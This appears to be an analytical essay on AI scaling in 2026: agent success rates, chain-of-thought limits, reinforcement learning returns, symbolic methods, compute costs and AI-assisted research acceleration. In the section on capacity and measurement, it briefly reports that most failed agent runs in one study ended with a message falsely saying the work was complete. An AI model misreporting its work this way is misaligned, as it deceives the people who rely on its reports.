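| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looks at a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. He puts this at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for some tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on the best-known benchmark, from the testing organisation METR, are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark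 estimates would be three to four times as long as Naam's.

OpenAI's two figures also suggest that length is not the main problem. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) models a long task as a chain of independent steps, so an agent with a 90 percent chance of success at each step completes six steps 53 percent of the time. If failures built up this way, 80 percent success at 16 minutes would mean about 11 percent at 160 minutes (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The actual rate for tasks of about that length is 46 percent. Agents may be recovering from some of their errors. They also probably fail at some kinds of task even when the task is short, and succeed at others even when it is long.

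### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence is the experiment with the two papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. The experiment is good evidence of a gap, but a single measurement can't show that the gap is growing.

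Naam notes that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's benchmark would predict. But this compares tidy benchmark tasks with messy real ones, and a messy task may still be verifiable, as much of OpenAI's programming is. OpenAI also warns that researchers change what they delegate. If they hand over harder work as models improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

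METR has begun to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its results from November. In one task, models designed a new test for AI models, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Performance on this open-ended task is therefore poor but improving. Models could still be improving faster on verifiable tasks, which would widen the gap between the two kinds of work, but nobody has a common scale for comparing the rates.

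### Capacity, training or measurement

Some of the gap comes from how people build tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Benchmarks made this way leave out the work that is hardest for models, so they overstate what models can do outside the benchmarks. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) adds that people may disagree about whether a real task was done well. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

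Such disagreement makes success hard to score, but it can't account for clear failures. Both reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were confident, and the agents' own reviewing program rejected the papers too. Both papers also exceeded a nine-page limit, which can be checked without judgement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of ten models with one harness in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

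Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, attributes the gap to the training signal. Reinforcement learning needs a result that a program can check, so it has improved programming and mathematics much more than writing or consulting, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Ding and Wang similarly argue that progress is limited by a shortage of verified information about the world, which compute alone does not supply. This explanation gives supporters of scaling some hope, since reinforcement learning would also improve judgement if it had a good enough signal.

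The results by type of task only loosely fit the idea that agents do better on work that is easier to check. Code for running models is fairly easy to check, because it either gives the right output quickly or doesn't, but agents succeeded at it only a quarter of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 69 percent success rate for communication, which is much harder to score. The comparison is rough, because the tasks also differ in length and difficulty.

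An exact measure of success did not guarantee good ideas either. METR had six models try to shorten the training of a small language model in a public contest scored by training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each percent. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the models' ideas usable, but many not very original. But contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so the easy ideas were gone.

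Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that AI is missing "subjective intelligence", the capacity to deal with questions such as how to live a good life. The essay contrasts this with "objective intelligence", which solves problems with checkable answers. It claims that nobody can train or validate the subjective kind, and that AI has no more of it than in 2022. But people acquire judgement without an answer key, through experience and correction from teachers. Developers can also use experts' verdicts as a training signal, though these are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. METR's ratings also count against the claim that AI hasn't improved in this respect.

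The research agents' behaviour is better evidence of a specific weakness. A model that could list the fatal flaw but not rank it above the trivial ones already had the knowledge it needed. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, developers could use them to train better researchers. They can't yet tell whether the reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. A more decisive experiment would train a model on experts' rankings of flaws in some fields and test it in others. If its judgement improved only in the fields it had trained on, however many rankings it saw, that would be good evidence of a missing capacity.

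### Choosing which problems matter

An agent that finished every project well would still need someone or something to choose the projects. Kit Yates argues in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that this judgement will become the scarce resource in mathematics. A machine could prove that the square of a number divisible by two is divisible by four, then that the square of a number divisible by three is divisible by nine, and continue forever without adding a new idea. Yates wants journals and universities to reward people for deciding which questions and results matter. Mathematicians had agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important long before computers existed, so the proof doesn't refute his argument.

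OpenAI's experience with agents mostly supports Yates. Agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, and complained that agents lack "research taste". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, which would be a serious fault if they set a field's agenda.

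The division of labour has started to shift, however. Some pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic, although people still controlled the research there. If human judgement were about to become the limiting factor, METR might have seen some sign of it.

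Yates's argument also combines a prediction with a question of authority. Which results other mathematicians will use is a factual question that a model could learn to answer from past papers and their influence. But people's values partly determine what they ought to care about, and a model that predicted their choices perfectly would still not have the right to choose for them. The prediction will also take a long time to test, because Yates notes that the importance of some mathematical ideas became clear only decades later, and no AI system has been choosing problems for that long.

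## Whether recent gains came from scale or from added parts

Supporters and critics of scaling both cite the successes of 2026 as evidence for their view. Supporters point out that neural networks kept improving as companies gave them more compute. Critics point to what the companies also added, such as written reasoning, reinforcement learning, better memory and programs that check answers. The two sides are often talking about the same system, and they disagree partly about what "scaling" means.

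In 2020 "scaling" meant a larger network and more text, with a formula that predicted the loss. By November 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was talking about a new scaling law for computation used while answering. Marcus complained that the term had once come with precise predictions but now meant only "I think it will get better, not sure how much". His point about prediction was fair. He also guessed that the newer kind of scaling would work best in closed domains such as mathematics, and that guess has held up quite well.

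Asking whether the older method would have done as well with the same compute is more useful than asking what to call an advance. If it would have, the gain came from compute. If not, the change of method mattered. It also helps to ask whether the new method would have worked with the old amount of compute, because the answer to both questions is often no. For example, Wei and colleagues found that written steps helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters. That gain required both scale and the new method, so it can't be divided into a share from each.

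### A limit that written steps removed

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and somebody keeps swapping two of the cups. A person can follow the ball by remembering its position and updating it after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately almost certainly can't follow the ball through every list of swaps, however well its developers train it.

This is because the network has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole input at once, but only later layers can use its results. A network with 50 layers does 50 rounds of work, whether the list contains ten swaps or ten million. Making the network wider adds work within each round but doesn't add rounds.

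A network can process some long lists in very few rounds. To find out whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of various switches, it can count the presses of the light's switch, because their order doesn't matter. Tracking a ball under one of three cups is harder because the order of the swaps affects the result. If the ball starts in first place, swapping the cups in first and second place and then those in second and third takes it to third place, but doing this in the opposite order leaves it in second. A network can still save time by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, which turns 1,000 swaps into 500 combined moves, then 250, and after ten rounds a single move. But a million swaps would take 20 rounds, so a network of fixed depth has too few rounds once the list is long enough.

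A cleverer shortcut exists for up to four cups. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody expects one for five, because it would prove that two classes of problem are the same, and complexity theorists believe they differ. The limit therefore rests on an unproved conjecture, and it concerns lists of unlimited length. It also applies to following a chess game from the squares where each move starts and ends, and to working out what a piece of code does.

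*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon the limit appears. The researchers trained small transformers to follow rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. In a single pass, networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 steps respectively, even though training had given them the correct result after every step. A four-layer network that wrote down the result after each step got every answer right on sequences of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, it was right less than 2 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

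Writing out intermediate steps helps because each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can read what the earlier ones produced. The network then only has to apply the next swap to the last arrangement. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do. If the number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that theorists class as tractable. The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer and show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

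Writing out results takes extra computation, much of which has to happen in sequence. Reading 1,000 swaps and writing 1,000 results takes roughly twice as much work as reading alone, but the model has to write the results one after another. Other problems need far more steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for checking whether a route connects two points in a network needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, or about a million for an input of 1,000 tokens.

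Real models also make mistakes that their theoretical limits don't explain. In one test, He and colleagues asked the downloadable model Qwen3-32B which way an object would face after a series of rotations, and gave it the result of every possible rotation. When the model wrote out its full reasoning, it was right 62 percent of the time after four rotations and 29 percent after eight. Without the reasoning, it was right at most 3 percent of the time. Writing out the steps had removed the theoretical limit, but the model was still seriously unreliable.

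Written reasoning is a real change of method by the test of equal compute, because a wider network that answers in one pass would still fail on long lists. Adding layers does help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so ordinary scaling can greatly extend the lists a network can handle. Written reasoning also needs no special component for tracking cups, although engineers can add one. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model with unchanged weights reads individual events and an added layer keeps track of the exact state.

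Transformers have this weakness partly because they lack an ability that older networks had. A recurrent network passes a running summary from each word to the next, and Merrill and colleagues found that one recurrent layer was enough to learn the rearrangements. But recurrent networks have to process words in order, which makes training on huge amounts of text slow. Transformers process words in parallel during training, and written reasoning restores step-by-step processing when the model answers. Written reasoning, which looks like an added part, therefore replaces something that designers gave up in order to scale.

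He and colleagues also compared how much size and written reasoning contributed to scores on a set of mathematics problems. They tested four downloadable models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, the largest model solved a third of the problems and the weakest about an eighth. Removing the reasoning lowered each model's score by 52 to 60 percentage points, so the larger models depended on it as much as the smaller ones did.

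### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning taught models to use written reasoning much better, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, giving each model many attempts at every problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

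The trained models did better than the base models when each had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 200, it has a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60 percent will seem to have taught it something new, although the base model could already solve the problem. Training can also make a model stop using an approach that seldom works but is the only one that solves certain problems. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered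 the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues examined 25 school problems that a base model rarely solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a small model could solve, so that model had not reached its full capacity.

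At equal compute, though, sharpening an existing ability can be a large gain. A base model that needs 256 attempts uses 256 times as much computation as one attempt, and something still has to pick out the right answer. A checker can do that for a program with tests, but not for a business plan. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A base model that succeeds once in a billion attempts needs about 700 million for an even chance of success. Training that makes the model succeed reliably has, for practical purposes, created an ability.

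Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. It solved some problems that its base model failed in every attempt, and it tended to gain most where the base model had been weakest. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) used invented operations on strings of letters. The model first learned the individual operations, and reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, including in longer combinations than it had practised. Training it to predict text from the same data did not teach it to do this.

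The order of the tasks may also matter, since a model can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it makes eight attempts per visit at a problem that it solves once in a million tries, it will earn a reward about once in 125,000 visits. If training on easier problems first raises its success rate to one in a hundred, it will earn a reward about once in 13 visits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

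Reinforcement learning can improve the steps a network writes out, but it does not remove the limit on what the network can compute in a single pass. After He and colleagues trained small networks on 32-step rearrangements with three algorithms, the networks scored 71 to 80 percent with their written steps and no better than guessing without them.

Most likely, short training mainly sharpens what a model can already do, while longer and more varied training can also combine old skills into new ones. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small open models and short training runs, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, some of which get as much compute in later training as in pretraining. Companies have not released the base versions of those models, so outsiders can't give them thousands of attempts to see what they could do before the later training.

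Pretraining and reinforcement learning affect each other. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because the model starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes as it learns. If that is right, a larger pretraining run will increase the benefit of the same reinforcement learning, so comparing final scores will not separate their contributions.

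### Lean and its library

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the proof depended heavily on two tools that are not neural networks: Lean, the symbolic system that checked the proof, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have no equivalent, so Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to them.

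Lean clearly helped establish that the proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A model can also use Lean to find out immediately which of its attempts fail, and mathlib saves it from proving every basic theorem again.

But Lean's checker only tests the arguments it is given. It could reject a faulty argument about a chain of theta lifts, but Claude proposed how long the chain should be. In the announcement thezvi quotes, Alpöge says that he and Claude discovered the proof and "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that writing the Lean code was only part of the work.

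The size of the code does not show how much mathlib contributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the original proof was longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, which could make the library's contribution look minor. But the shortened version is only a small fraction of mathlib's length, and a short proof can rely heavily on a library.

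Lean and mathlib may have been necessary for a proof in this form, but they don't explain why AI systems improved so much in a single year. Lean dates from the early 2010s, and earlier models and mathematicians could use it too. The biggest change in 2026 was in the models' ability, although Alpöge's guidance was also important.

Marcus has a stronger case about how far the success will spread, since he correctly predicted in 2024 that automatic checking would help mathematics more than other fields. But this limit on where the combination works does not show that the network needs symbolic machinery inside it, just as a mathematician's use of Lean does not show that something is missing from the mathematician's brain.

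### The symbols that Astra wrote

Marcus claimed success more directly in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games. He had argued for nearly a decade, often to hostile responses, that AI systems need symbolic world models. He called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly created and manipulated such models in some of its most impressive work. In one game, Astra kept abbreviated notes on its current level, the direction a central hub was facing, the lengths of the moving parts and which control performed each operation.

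This supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful for reasoning about something new. A short rule that covers every position is easier to apply and correct than a long record of past screens. But he has also argued that networks trained on examples will not reliably acquire this ability, and that engineers should combine them with explicit symbolic machinery. If Astra learned to write and use its notation through ordinary training, that is evidence against this second argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted in 1988 that a network could serve as the hardware for a system that manipulates symbols. Astra may be such a network, with symbols it learned in training rather than symbols an engineer built in.

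The dispute is about whether a network can use symbolic notation without a separate symbolic engine. People invented the notation in Astra's training text, so the network did not have to discover logic or programming from nothing. A supporter of Marcus could raise this as an objection, but children also learn algebra from other people, and the origin of the notation doesn't determine whether a network can use it.

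It matters more whether Astra or a conventional program carries out the rules. If Astra writes rules and a conventional program runs them, the complete system is neurosymbolic, but if Astra works out what its own notes imply, the network is doing the symbolic work. ARC Prize describes two harnesses that preserve the model's notes or reasoning, and mentions no program that runs the rules. This favours the second explanation, though OpenAI's own system could still contain a special component.

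Marcus acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how Astra works. The public does not know whether its design includes anything specifically symbolic, how much compute went into each stage of training, or whether OpenAI rewarded it for writing compact rules. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can say whether an older design with the same compute would have done as well. Marcus also claimed vindication before there was much evidence on robustness, which he considered the key question.

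ARC Prize's results show how extra computation interacted with one added part, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra scored much higher at maximum reasoning effort than at medium. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, it scored above 98 percent at every level from medium upwards. More thinking made up for some of the missing memory, but it made almost no difference once the model could keep its reasoning.

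Symbolic parts that engineers build in can still be very efficient. In the Tufts experiment that Marcus reports, the hybrid solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi in 95 percent of attempts, while the best purely neural robot controller managed 34 percent. On a four-block version, which it had not seen in training, the hybrid succeeded in 78 percent of attempts and the neural controllers in none. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Case and Danger report that their program, which has no neural network, spends about $0.000035 on computing per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, over 5,000 times less than 2025 contest entries with similar scores, although those entries faced a different set of puzzles.

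These are better examples of what Marcus proposed, because their designers added the symbolic machinery deliberately. They show that it can save a great deal of compute on tasks that suit it. However, the neural systems in the comparisons were far from the strongest of 2026, so a much larger network might still be able to learn the same tasks.

### Better algorithms and more compute

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues applied a version of the equal-compute test to more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023, measured on two standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer needs only about 35 percent as much compute for the same result after a year. Even so, they found that growth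 in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

That estimate assumes an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. Earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

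Most of the difference came from innovations that help more at larger scale, especially the replacement of recurrent networks by transformers. Suppose two methods perform equally well with one unit of compute, but the old one needs C^1.25 units to match what the new one does with C units. The new method's advantage then grows with the amount of compute a developer has.

| Compute for the new method | Compute for the old method | Saving |
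|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 100 times |
| 1 trillion | 1 quadrillion | 1,000 times |

The numbers are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared recurrent networks with transformers. Including such effects, they could account for a gain of about 6,930 times. Part of that figure depends on extending trends from smaller experiments to the size of leading models. Many of the other innovations they tested saved a similar proportion at every scale, so some good ideas help even without a huge computer.

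This helps explain why both sides can cite the same history. A researcher with a small computer would have seen only a modest benefit from the transformer, while a company with an enormous computer would have needed thousands of times more compute to get the same results without it. The gains depended on both the new architecture and the scale at which people used it.

Both estimates stop in 2023 and mainly measure how well models predict text. They do not cover the later growth of reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, whose benefits depend heavily on the task. Estimating those benefits would require running old and new training methods at several levels of compute and testing the results on the same unfamiliar problems. Only a few companies could afford to do this at the scale of the leading models.

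## What further scaling costs and how much it returns

AI developers reach a resource barrier when an ability needs more compute or data than anyone can obtain. How close they are to one depends on how much compute each improvement takes and how fast compute and methods are improving.

### A million times more compute

Kaplan and colleagues found that using ten times as much compute reduced a language model's loss by about 11%, which means the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Halving the loss would therefore take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

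According to Genewein and colleagues, each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same computation. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year. At these rates a millionfold increase would take just under six years, but spending would have to grow about 190-fold in that time. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI. That is about $40 billion a year, and 190 times as much would be more than $7 trillion. If spending stayed level, better hardware and algorithms would need about nine years to supply the same increase.

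Part of the loss is uncertainty that no model could remove, so halving the total loss is the wrong target. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the corrected scaling formula implies that halving the remaining part would take about 50 times more compute, which is expensive but far less than a millionfold increase.

A small fall in error can also make a big difference to a long task, for example when one wrong step ruins the task and errors are independent.

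| Error rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time. This is only a rough guide, since OpenAI's success rates fall more slowly with task length than this rule implies, and there is no simple way to convert the loss into errors per step.

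### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, judge the scaling laws by the standards of scientific computing. Scientists often use Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Cutting its error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, a number they already consider high. With an exponent of 0.1, which they choose as a generous figure for LLMs, the same improvement takes 10 billion times the resources, and with the exponent of 0.05 for compute, it takes 10^20 times. They conclude that making LLMs reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

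The title overstates the argument. Coveney and Succi define a wall as a point beyond which extra resources make the results worse, and they accept that LLMs have not reached one. They claim only that the returns are already too small to be worth pursuing.

Coveney and Succi suggest two reasons why the exponents are so low. The first is that rare, extreme values are hard to estimate from samples. A network can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs where extremes are much more common, and they think this is part of what allows it to learn. In their example, one measure of uncertainty is 100 times as large, so reaching the same accuracy takes 100², or 10,000, times as many samples. They also note that the components most transformers use may restrain such extremes. The mechanism is plausible, but they have not measured whether it limits real models.

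The second reason concerns chance patterns, and Coveney and Succi take it from Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo. They call a correlation spurious if a random process could have produced it. Most strings of ones and zeros are too irregular to be shortened. Only about one in 10^39 strings of 1,024 digits can be shortened by 13 percent, and the share shrinks as strings get longer. Coveney and Succi treat this share as the ratio of true to spurious correlations, and infer that spurious ones overwhelm true ones as data grows.

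That inference doesn't follow, because the calculation counts every possible string and people don't write random strings. Text remains highly compressible at any length, since the same grammar and facts keep recurring. More examples can also expose coincidences. If a researcher records 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts about ten people, with each answer equally likely, about 490 of the 499,500 pairs of facts will match for all ten people by chance. With 100 people, practically none will. A larger body of text is partly like recording more facts about each person, which adds coincidences, and partly like adding people, which removes them, so its size alone doesn't show whether coincidences increase. The falling error on text outside the training data is better evidence, because a coincidence in the training data would not help a model predict that text.

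Coveney and Succi also concede that the loss does not measure an answer's quality the way a simulation's error does. A slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm, especially in written reasoning that the model can revise. This undermines the inference that low exponents lead to unreliable answers.

Results since then suggest that the step was wrong. In the syllogism tests by Dong and colleagues, the share of cases in which the model got the answer, the explanation or both wrong fell from 18 percent for a GPT-4 model to 7 percent for GPT-5. If such errors fell only in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power 0.05, this drop would have taken about 160 million times more compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grows only about fourfold a year.

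AI-written proofs now also meet the standard of mathematics, which is as strict as any in science. Lean checks each step of these proofs, an arrangement close to Coveney and Succi's proposal that LLMs generate ideas and other components evaluate them. Their worry about reliability has held up better where no such checker exists. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

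### How much data is left

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun's comparison with a child assumed an LLM trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training on all 300 trillion, 15 times as much, would divide the data penalty in the scaling formula by about 2.7, but developers can make that gain only once.

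Developers can extend the supply of training data with synthetic data generated by models, but only if they can get the verified information that Ding and Wang consider scarce. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems and 600 are right. Training on all of them would teach the model 400 mistakes. If a checker accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of the wrong ones, 620 solutions remain, 20 of them wrong.

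In mathematics and much of programming, spending more on computing can therefore make up for the shortage of data, because answers are easy to check. Biographies and business strategies are harder to check. Agents can also gather data by acting in the real world, but only as fast as events happen.

### The returns to reinforcement learning

Much of the recent growth in training compute has gone into reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this use of compute gives poor returns. He compared two charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more test-time compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent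 would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 fitted this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining compute for each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers had estimated that a gain of that size would take about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as test-time compute, Ord estimated that it would take a million times more compute to achieve the same gain.

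Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because companies were spending so little on it. If it costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord calculated that for a million-fold increase from that point, xAI would have to replace every chip in its giant Colossus data centre with five data centres and use five years of the world's electricity.

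A plausible cause of the low returns is how little information reinforcement learning provides per token. In pretraining, the model learns how wrong its prediction of each token was. In reinforcement learning, an agent might generate a million tokens on a long task and then learn only whether it succeeded. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, that gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens.

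Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but questions the numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the slopes from a few points. The slope can also change. In one study at much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled it, and doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100. His figure of a million is even less certain, because it combines several rough estimates.

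The reply also disputes the claim that long reasoning will keep models expensive to run. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million for the same score, and the total cost had fallen by roughly two thirds even though each token was more expensive.

Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning before cheap gains from reinforcement learning ended. The essay *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. No slowdown was visible by November 2026. That is evidence against the early end of the forecast, but not necessarily against Ord's slope, because companies may have spent more on reinforcement learning, and they keep that spending secret.

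### Cheaper abilities and faster research

The price of an existing ability is falling very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach a certain score on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows over time, from about 75-fold a year when a model has just reached a new score to about 5-fold a year two years later.

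Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which costs fell about 25-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only threefold on another. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports Epoch AI's own reservations that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that customers save less than the estimates suggest because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

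Higher spending on each task doesn't seem to explain recent progress. An analysis by Redwood Research found that the length of tasks that models could complete kept doubling about every three months even under strict cost limits. According to the analysis, however, models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the models look more affordable than they are.

All these prices are for abilities that some model already has. They show that high prices seldom last, but not that anyone can afford the next ability. Staying at the frontier has become far more expensive. Anthropic now spends on compute at an annual rate about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023.

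Progress has also sped up for reasons other than money. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after an investigation that included unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

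METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. The models mainly assisted human researchers. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI let them work about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because an individual's speed is not the same as the company's overall pace.

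These findings matter for the cost of scaling because the scaling laws assume a fixed method. If models help researchers find better methods, the next improvement will need less compute, which offsets some of the compute used to run the models. But progress still depends on compute. Anthropic's training compute could still be growing at its old rate, even though that growth would not explain the acceleration, and its AI assistants also need compute to run.

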